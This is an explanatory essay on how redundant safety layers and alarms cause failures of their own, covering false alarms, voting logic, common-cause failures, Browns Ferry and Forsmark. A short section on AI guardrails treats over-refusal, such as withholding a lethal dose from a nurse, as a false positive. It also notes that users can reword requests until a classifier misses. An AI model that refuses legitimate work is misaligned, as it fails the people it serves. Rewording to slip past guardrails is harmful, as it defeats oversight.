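# How redundant safety layers and alarm systems create failures of their own

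## What safety layers and alarms are for, and how they can do harm

A safety layer is any device, program, rule or person whose job is to stop a hazard from causing harm. Nuclear plants, refineries, airliners, hospitals and AI systems all have several, including alarms. These layers prevent many accidents, but occasionally they cause one. In October 1966, a zirconium lining came loose inside Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, and blocked the flow of coolant, causing two fuel elements to partly melt. The designers had added the lining late in the design to give better protection in a meltdown (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 2016).

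A new layer therefore has a cost as well as a benefit, and whether it makes the whole system safer depends on both.

### The basic terms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts hardware, software (which includes staff and procedures as well as computer code), and the management that maintains them both as safety layers. An ordinary house has a similar mix of layers, including the smoke detector, the sprinkler, the rule against leaving a hot pan unattended, and the neighbour who smells burning.

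In engineering, *redundancy* means having more than one layer or component able to do the same protective job, such as two smoke detectors in one hallway. The second may work all the time alongside the first, like the engines of an airliner, or sit idle until the first fails, like a backup generator. The engine and generator examples come from Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), which examines how aviation regulators reason about backups. The components can also be of different kinds, as when a heat detector backs up a smoke detector.

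*Defence in depth* means arranging several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In the house, fire-resistant furniture makes a fire less likely, the detector catches it early, an extinguisher may put it out, a closed door slows it down, and the fire brigade comes last. A chemical plant has more layers. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Introduction*, a set of teaching slides on safety-critical systems, lists them from the inside out, starting with a process design that has less in it to go wrong, followed by ordinary controls, alarms, automatic safety systems, relief valves, physical barriers and the surrounding community's emergency services. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Defense in depth*, gives the aim as not relying exclusively on any single layer, however robust. The IAEA adds the condition that the layers must be effective independently of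 one another.

A *demand* is an occasion when a dangerous condition is present and the layer should act, such as a real fire for a smoke detector. Demands on many safety systems are rare. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a low-demand system as one that has to act no more than once a year. Engineers rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. A *miss* is a demand on which the layer does not act, as when a smoke detector with a flat battery stays silent during a fire. Because demands are rare, a dead device can go unnoticed for years, so its probability of failure on demand depends heavily on how often someone tests it.

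The opposite error is to act without cause. A *false alarm* is a warning or block when no danger is present, such as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast. When the layer is a *classifier*, an automated system that sorts requests, outputs or actions into allowed and blocked, this error is usually called a false positive. A *spurious trip* is an automatic protective action taken when no danger is present, such as a sprinkler going off in a kitchen with no fire or an airbag inflating without a crash. A broken part may be the cause, but a device that works as designed can make the same error. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the examples of a fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight and another that reacts to a welder's torch. The torch is the more difficult case because its flame is real, even though there is no danger.

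### Layers that act, and alarms that need somebody

Some safety layers act without a human decision. A reactor trip shuts down the chain reaction when a reading passes a set limit. A relief valve opens when the pressure beneath it is high enough to lift it. A chatbot's classifier withholds an answer before any employee sees it.

The international standard IEC 62682, as quoted in training material from IChemE (2021), the chemical engineers' institution, defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that indicates to an operator a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition needing a timely response. An alarm therefore protects people only if an operator notices it, understands it and acts in time. For that reason, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. A household smoke detector meets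 these requirements easily because it has one sound, one meaning and one required action. They are harder to meet in a control room with hundreds of alarms.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the sounder, the operator and the valve or switch the operator uses as a single safety function. All of them have to work, so the least reliable one limits the reliability of the whole function. Suppose the equipment fails on 1 demand in 100 and the operator on 1 in 10. The chance that both work is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, so the function fails on about 11 demands in 100. With perfect equipment, it would still fail on 10.

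HSE gives one in ten as the typical failure rate for an operator in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may be able to claim 1 in 100, but no better. These figures are planning conventions, not measurements of any particular control room, and a badly designed system could do much worse. They do show how little protection a regulator is prepared to credit to an alarm. Alarms are still worth having because they come early, so an operator who responds in good time can correct the fault before the automatic trip has to act. An operator can also recognise a false alarm.

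### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose one layer misses 1 demand in 100. Add a second that also misses 1 in 100, and suppose that the misses of one have nothing to do with the misses of the other. The second layer will then fail on one in every hundred of the occasions when the first has failed, so the chance that both miss is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If each safety layer fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, two layers will fail together one time in ten thousand and three layers one time in a million. Buying a second device is easy, whereas making a single device a hundred times more reliable may be very expensive or beyond anyone's skill. Downer traces the modern idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build dependable computers from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical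 machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave, which could make the whole system more reliable than any of its parts.

Redundancy also appeals to engineers because it lets them prove reliability they could not test. The US aviation regulator requires each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing even a thousand copies at once would take more than a century. Engineers can instead multiply probabilities. If tests show that a component fails with probability 1 in 10,000 over some period, then on paper two of them fail together with probability 1 in 100 million. Downer objects that the resulting figure looks like a measurement but rests on assumptions that are very hard to check.

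The first of these is independence. Strictly, the chance that both layers miss is the chance that the first misses, multiplied by the chance that the second misses *given that the first already has*. The simple calculation uses the second layer's ordinary miss rate instead. If the second layer misses half of the demands that the first one misses, for example because both detectors run off the same dead circuit, the pair misses 1 in 200. That is only half the miss rate of one detector, and fifty times the rate the simple calculation gives. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several layers that they had counted as separate. Testing each device alone will not reveal the problem, since each still misses 1 in 100.

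The calculation also assumes that the layers do no harm themselves. Suppose an imaginary plant faces one demand a year. With one layer it has an accident every 100 years on average, and with two independent layers every 10,000. If the second layer also starts an accident of its own once in 1,000 years, the plant has an accident about every 900 years, which is nine times better than with one layer instead of a hundred times better. Each extra layer has fewer accidents left to prevent, but the hazard it adds stays the same. If the same device were added to a plant that already had two harmless layers, accidents would become ten times as frequent, going from one in 10,000 years to roughly one in 1,000.

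Engineering standards make this hard to see. As Lundteigen and Rausand point out, the main international standard for such systems, IEC 61508, classes a spurious trip as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the equipment in a safe state. But their slides also list its consequences, which include lost production, strain on equipment that stops and starts, extra danger during the restart, and a loss of confidence in the safety system. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) adds that operators who no longer trust a device may *bypass* it by switching it off, silencing it or working around it. A failure classed as safe can therefore lead to a real danger being missed later.

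The remaining assumption is that people behave as they did before the second layer was added. If an inspector who knows of a second inspector grows careless and misses 1 fault in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the pair misses 1 in 1,000, and most of the expected gain is lost. The managers of a plant may also feel well protected and run it harder. If demands on the safety layers then come ten times as often, so do accidents, even though neither layer has got worse. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan calls these two effects "social shirking" and "overcompensation".

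None of this makes redundancy a mistake. The critics whom Downer cites rarely object to backups themselves, but they dispute how reliable the calculations say those backups make a system. In experiments, backups of different design appear to be safer than identical ones, but they are less safe than they would be if they failed independently.

### The Swiss cheese picture

In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known image of defence in depth, in which each safety layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. Some holes are mistakes that someone has just made. Others have been there for years, such as a design flaw, an inspection that nobody carries out, or a rule that does not fit the work. The holes open, close and move. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next normally stops it, but an accident happens when the holes line up and the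 hazard passes through every slice.

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook makes an argument similar to the Swiss cheese model. He argues that a catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine, and that it would not happen if any one of them were missing. He also argues that a large system always runs with some faults because removing them all would cost too much. This part of the picture is useful because it explains how a plant can work for years with several things wrong, and because it shifts attention from the last person to make a mistake to the conditions that were there beforehand.

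The Swiss cheese model is weaker as a guide to what to do next. It doesn't explain why the holes line up, so a reader may easily assume that they do so by chance, when a single cause can make the same hole in several slices. The slices can also only fail to stop an accident, whereas a real safety device can cause one, for example by breaking off and blocking the coolant. And adding a slice doesn't change the others, whereas in Cook's view the remedies organisations adopt after an accident usually make the system more complex and more tightly connected, which creates new hidden faults.

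The picture also suggests only two remedies, filling a hole or adding a slice. It cannot show a third, which is to remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, prefer this option and rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. They take that ranking from Leveson's earlier work and offer no new data for it.

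### Guardrails on AI systems

Safety layers on AI systems are called *guardrails*. One is built into the model through refusal training, in which developers train it to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Others are outside the model. One classifier may check a user's request before the model receives it, and another may check the model's answer before the user sees it. Either can block what it checks.

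An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages or changing files. It needs additional safety layers because its actions can do damage as well as its words. Developers may confine it to a closed-off part of a computer, limit it to a list of permitted commands, or run a second program that monitors it and can stop it. They may also require human approval through an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to permit the agent's next action, such as deleting a folder or making a payment.

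The older safety vocabulary applies fairly well to AI systems. A harmful request is a demand, and an answer that should have been blocked is a miss. Refusing to tell a nurse the lethal dose of a drug is a false positive. Refusal training, classifiers and command lists act automatically, as a relief valve does. The approval prompt is a kind of alarm, because it protects only if the person reads it, understands what the agent is about to do, and is willing to say no.

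In one respect, a low miss rate is less reassuring for a guardrail than for a refinery's safety layers because, unlike a fire, a person can deliberately look for gaps. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request until it passes, so a miss rate of 1 in 100 on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how well the guardrail will hold against that person.

Safety layers and alarms do harm in six main ways:

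- joint failure, when one cause disables several layers together;
- harmful action, when a protective device starts an accident or makes one worse;
- ignored alarms, when people who have heard too many false ones stop responding;
- misread alarms, when signals come too fast or point to the wrong fault;
- relaxed people, who take less care because they know of another check;
- blocked work, when a safeguard stops something legitimate and people look for a way around it.

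## How adding a layer trades missed dangers against false alarms

When any one of several safety layers can stop an action, a dangerous action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single false alarm blocks a safe action. Adding layers therefore makes missed dangers rarer and false alarms more common.

Ye illustrates this with two shut-off valves, one after the other in a pipeline. In an emergency either valve can stop the flow, so one can stick open without causing harm. In normal running both must stay open, and either can cut off the flow by closing without cause. Adding the second valve therefore makes the plant more likely to stop the flow in an emergency, but also more likely to shut down by mistake.

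### How false alarms add up

Let *f* be the chance that a layer wrongly blocks a safe case, and let *n* be the number of layers. One layer lets the case through with probability 1 − *f*. If the layers err independently, all of them let it through with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one blocks it is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If five layers each wrongly block 1% of safe cases, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of safe cases. Ten such layers block 9.6%, and fifty block 39.5%.

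If a bank runs every payment through five such checks, each of which also misses 1 fraud in 10, the first check stops 90% of all frauds. Only 1 fraud in 10,000 gets past the first four checks, so the fifth stops 9 in every 100,000. The fifth check catches one ten-thousandth as many frauds as the first but inconveniences almost as many honest customers.

Independence matters less for false alarms than for misses. If the same unusual but honest payments, such as large purchases abroad, set off all five checks, the total false-alarm rate could be as low as 1%. If no honest payment sets off more than one check, the total is 5%, barely above the figure for independent checks. Overlap therefore spares honest customers some false alarms, but checks similar enough to share false alarms will probably share misses too.

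### Voting between devices

Engineers can make false alarms rarer by having devices vote. In a two-out-of-three (2oo3) system, the plant has three sensors and shuts down only when at least two signal danger. Ye's two valves form a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system, and a single device is 1oo1.

The standard formulas use four quantities:

- λ is the rate at which a device fails in a hidden and dangerous way, as when a sensor sticks at a normal reading;
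- τ is the time between the tests that reveal such failures;
- *s* is the rate at which a device falsely reports danger;
- *d* is the average time before somebody repairs a device that is giving a false report.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the formulas for misses. A device with failure rate λ has failed with a probability of about λ*t* at time *t* after its last test. If it is tested at intervals of τ, this probability rises from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, and averages λτ/2. The probability that two independent devices tested together have both failed is about (λ*t*)², which averages (λτ)²/3. Multiplying their separate averages gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low because both devices are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the test. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, writes the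 same result as four-thirds of the square of one device's probability of failure on demand.

A two-out-of-two system fails if either device has failed, which doubles the figure for one device. A two-out-of-three system fails if any two devices have failed. The three possible pairs each contribute (λτ)²/3, for a total of (λτ)².

Ye gives the matching formulas for spurious trips. Under two-out-of-two voting, either device can give the first false report, so first reports occur at a rate of 2*s*. The plant shuts down only if the other device also gives a false report before the repair, which has a probability of about *sd*, so the rate of spurious trips is 2*s*²*d*. Under two-out-of-three voting, any of the three devices can give the first false report and either of the other two can give the second, so the rate is 6*s*²*d*.

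The table applies these formulas to devices with 0.02 hidden failures a year and 0.01 false reports a year. Staff test them once a year, and a false report lasts six months on average because nobody notices it until the next test.

| Voting | Average probability of failure on demand | Result | Spurious trip rate | Result, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 0.01 | *s* | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2*s* | 0.02 |
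| 2oo2 | λτ | 0.02 | 2*s*²*d* | 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 0.0004 | 6*s*²*d* | 0.0003 |
| 2oo4 | (λτ)³ | 0.000008 | 12*s*²*d* | 0.0006 |

The first four rows match a worked example in PTQ (2024), a magazine for oil refiners. Compared with a single device, the one-out-of-two pair misses 75 times fewer demands but has twice as many spurious trips. The two-out-of-two pair has 100 times fewer spurious trips but misses twice as many demands. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both, with 25 times fewer misses and about 33 times fewer spurious trips.

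These are simplified formulas for identical, independent devices that rarely fail. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* compares the same arrangements using fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures combine. In its example, two-out-of-three voting cuts both kinds of failure by a factor of about 15, a smaller improvement than the one in the table.

Shared causes of failure account for part of such differences. The safety-engineering firm exida points out that when more of the faults are shared, a one-out-of-two pair misses more demands but has fewer spurious trips. The reverse is true of a two-out-of-two pair. Either pair then behaves more like a single device, so it loses some of the advantage it was built for and some of the disadvantage that came with it.

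### Why reactors use two out of three or two out of four

Reactor operators need both errors to be rare, since a missed danger could damage the core and every spurious trip means an unplanned shutdown and restart. Two-out-of-three voting suits them because one broken sensor can neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause an unnecessary one.

A system that shuts down a reactor when two of its three sensors signal danger can tolerate one false report or one failed sensor, but not while staff have a sensor out of service for testing or repair. If they set the missing sensor to count as a vote for shutdown, one false report from either of the others will shut down the reactor. If they bypass it, both of the others have to work. A fourth set of sensors, or channel, avoids this choice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that a two-out-of-four system with one channel bypassed runs as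 a two-out-of-three system during the test.

Some plants with four channels still put a channel in the tripped state while testing it. Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a product sheet for test equipment, explains that this leaves the reactor on one-out-of-three logic. With the numbers in the table, spurious trips would then occur 0.03 times a year, a hundred times the two-out-of-three rate. Many plants now bypass the channel instead. This makes a missed danger somewhat more likely, but the NRC allows it for a limited time because the added risk is very small.

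How staff carry out a repair can matter more than how often the devices fail. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a one-out-of-two pair that takes a month to repair. If staff disconnect both devices to repair one, and the plant keeps running, repairs add about 0.0015 to the average probability of failure on demand. Hidden failures add only 0.000026. If staff disconnect just the failed device, repairs add only 0.000037.

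Voting can also fail to prevent a false trip. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a turbine with three controllers and two-out-of-three voting. The system should have tolerated the loss of one controller, but the turbine tripped when one failed. The logs showed fire, gas and emergency-button signals all at once, although there was no emergency. The designers had built the system to favour safety over continued running whenever the conditions for tolerating a fault did not hold.

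### The threshold of a single detector

Lowering a single detector's threshold, the reading at which it sounds, also reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Suppose a smoke detector's readings average 10 in a safe room and 12 in a room with a fire, and in each case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 11, the detector misses 16% of fires and sounds in 16% of safe rooms. Lowering the threshold to 10 cuts the misses to about 2%, but the alarm then sounds in half of all safe rooms. Raising it to 12 cuts the false alarms to about 2%, but the detector then misses half of the fires.

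No threshold makes both errors rare, because readings from fires and safe rooms overlap. A better detector could reduce the overlap by responding more strongly to smoke, or less to steam, which would narrow the spread of readings in safe rooms. If fires gave an average reading of 14 instead of 12, a threshold of 12 would bring both errors down to about 2%.

Scientists face the same choice when they decide how much evidence to require for a discovery. A researcher who uses the common 5% criterion accepts a 5% chance of reporting an effect when none exists (a type I error), but may also miss a real effect (a type II error). Wuensch (1994), in *Evaluating the relative seriousness of type I versus type II errors*, notes that psychologists usually apply this criterion to small samples, which makes type II errors much more likely than type I. Wuensch thinks this is probably reasonable for much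 psychological research, though not necessarily for other work. A larger sample, like a better detector, makes misses less likely without adding false alarms.

Adding a layer that can block on its own has much the same effect as lowering a threshold, because the system stops more cases, both dangerous and safe. A developer who deliberately sets an AI system's classifier to block borderline requests is also choosing a low threshold. An added layer can do better than a lower threshold if it brings new information. A heat sensor next to a smoke sensor may help tell a fire from a steamy shower, provided the designer combines the two readings sensibly instead of letting either one set off the alarm.

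### Approval in organisations

The same arithmetic applies when the detectors are people. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme designs for organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, several people can approve projects independently, so the second person may still approve a project that the first rejected.

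Suppose each person approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and that they judge independently.

| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 20% |
| Hierarchy of two | 81% | 4% |
| Polyarchy of two | 99% | 36% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10% |

If approving a bad project is the dangerous error, the hierarchy works like a one-out-of-two safety system, because either person can stop a project. It approves a fifth as many bad projects as one person deciding alone, but rejects nearly twice as many good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many proposals are bad and how much harm the bad ones would do. An organisation that receives mostly good proposals and can recover easily from a failure may do better as a polyarchy.

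A majority vote of three people reduces both missed dangers and false alarms compared with one person's judgement, just as two-out-of-three voting does for sensors. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given the cost of each evaluation. That cost sets a practical limit on adding members. The Moore–Shannon theorem in reliability engineering shows that enough unreliable components can make a perfectly reliable system, but Sah (1991) objects that this would take an infinite number of them, which no organisation can afford.

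Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended the political scientist Martin Landau's work on how redundancy affects government performance. The resulting theory covers both kinds of error, launching when it is unsafe and delaying when it is safe, and Heimann applied it to NASA before and after the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. With *serial* approval, every office in a chain must agree to a launch. A dangerous launch then requires all of them to be wrong, but one mistaken office can ground a sound shuttle. With *parallel* approval, any of several offices can authorise the launch, so needless delays are rarer and dangerous launches more likely. Adding an office therefore protects the crew only if that office can block a launch, and makes a dangerous launch more likely if it can authorise one by itself.

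Delay is less clearly the safer error in medicine than it may seem in spaceflight. Heimann later compared NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), particularly the FDA's handling of new AIDS drugs. A regulator that approves a harmful drug may kill patients, and one that holds back an effective drug may leave patients to die of the disease. More stages of approval reduce the first danger and increase the second.

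### Always and never

With nuclear weapons, either error could be catastrophic. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem the "always/never" dilemma. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that political leaders want the weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without permission. Many measures that help with one demand make the other harder to meet.

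The two-person rule requires at least two people to agree on a step such as entering a launch code. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reports that almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to use some version of it. The rule makes an unauthorised launch less likely, because two people would have to break the rules together, but it also makes a lawful order more likely to fail, because either person could be dead, out of reach or unwilling to act.

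Pre-delegation makes the opposite trade. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised US commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. This meant that an enemy could no longer disable the whole arsenal by killing the president or cutting communications. But Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with this authority must be able to issue an order that looks genuine to everyone further down, without needing a code from Washington to unlock the weapons. Each such commander is therefore one more person who could start a nuclear war without permission.

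Governments can shift the balance over time. Narang (2020) suggests that some states may loosen control of their weapons as a crisis develops, because they cannot risk being unable to respond to an attack. This would weaken protection against unauthorised use just when tension is highest.

Scott Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that American leaders had asked their military to do the impossible. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his judgment that the military had done worse during the Cold War than people knew, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed the limits of organisations in general rather than incompetence in these particular ones.

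### When another layer is worth adding

Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (2012) gives a simple rule from military planning for when a backup is worth its cost. Suppose each unit sent to do a job succeeds independently with probability *q*, and success is worth *V*. A second unit makes a difference only when the first fails and the second succeeds, so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)*V* on average. If *q* is 0.9 and *V* is $1 million, the second unit adds $90,000 and is worth sending if it costs less than that.

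This rule leaves out false alarms, because it assumes that the second unit never spoils the first one's success. A safety layer can do so by blocking something that was safe. It is worth adding if

*p* · Δ*m* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · Δ*f* · *C* + *h*.

The left side is the average loss per case that the new layer prevents. The base rate, *p*, is the share of cases in which the danger is present, and *L* is the loss from each miss. Δ*m* is how much the layer lowers the chance that all the layers miss a danger. The right side is the average harm per case that the new layer adds. Δ*f* is the rise in the chance of a false alarm in a safe case, and *C* is the harm from each false alarm. The last term, *h*, is any other harm per case that the layer causes, such as accidents it starts, and can include running costs.

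Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, that a miss costs $10 million and a false alarm $2,000, and that the new layer raises the false alarm rate by one percentage point and does no other harm. The added false alarms cost 0.9999 × 0.01 × $2,000, or about $20 per case. If the existing layers miss 10% of dangers and the new one catches half of those, the miss rate falls by 0.05 (Δ*m*). The layer then prevents losses of 0.0001 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $50 per case, and is worth adding. If it misses nearly the same dangers as the others and catches only 1 in 20 of those they miss, Δ*m* is 0.005 and the benefit falls to $5 per case. This is less than the $20 cost of the added false alarms, so the layer does more harm than good even though it prevents some accidents.

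The same rule shows when to stop adding layers. Suppose each extra layer catches half of the dangers that still get through. The first saves $50 per case, the second $25 and the third $12.50, while each adds about $20 in false alarms, so only the first two are worth adding. If a layer also causes harm directly, even the first may not be worth adding. For example, if it caused a $10 million accident once in every 250,000 cases, *h* would be $40 per case. With the $20 in false alarms, the total harm would be $60, more than the $50 benefit.

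The inputs to this calculation are often guesses, especially the base rate of a rare disaster. If 1 case in 1,000 were dangerous instead of 1 in 10,000, even the layer with nearly the same blind spots would be worth adding, because it would prevent $50 of losses per case. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, neither layer would be worth adding. The cost of a false alarm is also hard to estimate, because it includes any effect on how people respond to the next alarm. And the people who deal with false alarms are often not the ones a missed danger would harm, so two groups can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether to add the layer.

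Reducing false alarms can also make a rejected layer worth adding. If an engineer cut the extra false alarms from 1% of safe cases to 0.2%, their cost would fall from $20 to $4 per case, which is less than the $5 of losses the rejected layer prevents.

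## Why separate layers fail together

Layers in the same plant or program usually have something in common, so they are rarely as independent as the simple arithmetic requires. One cause can disable several of them, which is called a common-cause failure. Some writers, including Sagan, call it a common-mode failure.

### What layers share

Layers in the same place are exposed to the same fire, flood or dust. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, although it can fly fairly safely on one. Downer reports that the industry had thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the plane sank below the ash. In July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its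 own pumps and fluid.

Layers may also share a power source, or depend on backup supplies that one event can disable. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency power equipment (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*).

A maintenance crew can put the same fault into several devices, for instance by calibrating them all with one faulty gauge. Parts of the same type and age tend to wear out at about the same time. A backup can also break while nobody is using it. In 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve part, which was rarely used, could fail unnoticed, and a single further fault could then cause a disaster.

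A backup with the same design as the main system has the same flaws, so both can fail under the same conditions. In June 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 and its backup, an exact copy, each produced a number too large to handle and shut down within milliseconds of each other. The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up.

In AI systems, the layers may share training data, and two models trained on much the same text may both fail to recognise the same dangerous command. Designers' blind spots are even harder to find, because people who overlook volcanic ash when they design an engine will also overlook it when they test one.

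### The beta factor

Engineers usually allow for common causes with a single number, the *beta factor*, written β. It is the share of a channel's failures that disable the other channels too, where a channel is one of several devices doing the same job. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then βp of that comes from shared causes and (1 − β)*p* from causes of its own. A system of *n* channels, any one of which is enough, fails if a shared cause strikes or if all the channels fail separately. The probability is approximately

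β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ.

Suppose each of two channels fails 1 time in 100 and 5% of those failures are shared. Both channels then fail together from a shared cause 5 times in 10,000 (0.05 × 0.01) and from separate causes about 0.9 times in 10,000 (0.0095²). In total, the pair fails about 5.9 times in 10,000, almost six times as often as an independent pair.

| Channels | Failures per 10,000 demands if independent | Failures per 10,000 demands if 5% are shared |
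|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

The third channel barely helps, because it doesn't prevent the 5 failures in 10,000 that come from shared causes. Cutting the shared portion of failures from 5% to 1% would help much more. Two channels would then fail together 2 times in 10,000, whereas at 5% the rate would stay at 5 in 10,000 or higher no matter how many channels were added.

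Shared causes also shrink the gains from voting. If 5% of failures are shared, a one-out-of-two pair reduces misses about 16-fold instead of the 75-fold calculated earlier, and a two-out-of-three system reduces them about 12-fold instead of 25-fold.

The method's weak point is the value of β. Joint failures are usually too rare to measure it at a single plant, so engineers often estimate it from checklists about how separate and how different the channels are. In the model, a shared cause also disables every channel, whereas a real one may disable only some of them. When that happens, a third or fourth channel adds more protection than the table shows.

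### Browns Ferry: one fire, two sets of safety equipment

On 22 March 1975, workers in the cable spreading room of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole where cables passed through the wall into the Unit 1 reactor building. The room was directly beneath the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. An earlier design change had required breaking the original seal to add cables. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), a bulletin to other reactor operators, the workers used a candle flame to check a temporary seal for air leaks. The seal was highly flammable and caught fire.

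The plant deliberately kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room than in the reactor building, so a draught drew the fire through the wall. The workers fought it in the cable room, apparently without realising that it was spreading in the reactor building.

The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence in Unit 1:

- At about 12:20 pm the fire started. Some 20 minutes later, controls and instruments began to behave oddly, especially those for emergency cooling.
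- At 12:51 the operator shut down the reactor. Its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling.
- At 12:54 the plant lost electrical boards that supplied cooling systems.
- At about 1:00 the main steam valves closed. Steam could no longer reach the condenser, and the main feedwater pumps lost the steam that drove them.
- At 1:20 operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure, so that pumps from the ordinary water system could refill the reactor.
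- At about 6:00 the relief valves lost their air supply and closed. Pressure rose again, and only the control rod drive pumps could still add water.
- At 9:50 operators regained control of the relief valves and the other pumps resumed.

The local fire brigade arrived at 1:45 pm, but plant staff thought water too risky to use on the fire. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff allowed it at about 7:00 pm and that the fire was out 45 minutes later. Operators restored normal shutdown cooling the next morning.

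The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them related to safety. The worst damage covered an area of roughly 40 feet by 20. As the insulation burned away, wires touched each other and the metal trays that held them, which cut off control power to valves, pumps and blowers. American plants typically had two redundant sets of safety equipment, but here a single fire could reach the cables of both. Lochbaum writes that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's.

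The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) calls the loss of redundant safety equipment the most significant aspect of the damage, but concludes that adequate cooling was always available. The water in Unit 1, normally 5.08 metres above the fuel, never fell to less than 1.22 metres above it. Operators kept the fuel covered largely with pumps designed for everyday running, and they had other options, such as using a pump from Unit 2. The plant still had defence in depth, but much of it came from equipment outside the emergency systems meant to provide it.

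American regulators issued guidance on the physical independence of electrical systems in February 1974, but Browns Ferry was an older design. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) points out that the plant received its construction permit in 1966, and that the fire revealed many things that had not been evident before. The NRC required barriers or distance between the two sets of circuits before the plant could restart, and in 1980 it published new fire rules for the whole industry (NRC, *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest*, 2014).

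### Forsmark: one surge, four sets of emergency power

Physical separation does not protect redundant equipment from an electrical fault that reaches all of it through the wiring. Forsmark 1, a Swedish reactor, had four sets of emergency power equipment, any two of which could keep the core cool. On 25 July 2006, maintenance work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected itself from the grid, and the voltage on its internal network dropped and then surged.

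The surge reached all four sets. Each set had a battery-backed power supply of the same design for its instruments and controls, and two of these supplies shut down. All four diesel generators started, but two failed to connect to their circuits because their speed sensors drew power from the supplies that had shut down. Operators also lost some control-room displays. They connected the two generators by hand after about 22 minutes. In the meantime, the other two sets cooled the core.

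The diesel generators were meant to provide power when other supplies failed, but each needed a working battery-backed supply to do so. Simply counting the generators would not have revealed this dependence. The event also illustrates the limit of the beta-factor model, since the surge disabled two sets and left two working. Four sets were therefore safer than two, but because all four had the same weakness, a slightly different surge might have disabled them all.

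### Independently written programs

Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Engineers therefore tried having separate teams write different programs for the same job, an approach called *N-version programming*. The system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s the method was in use in real equipment, including the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310. Its promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

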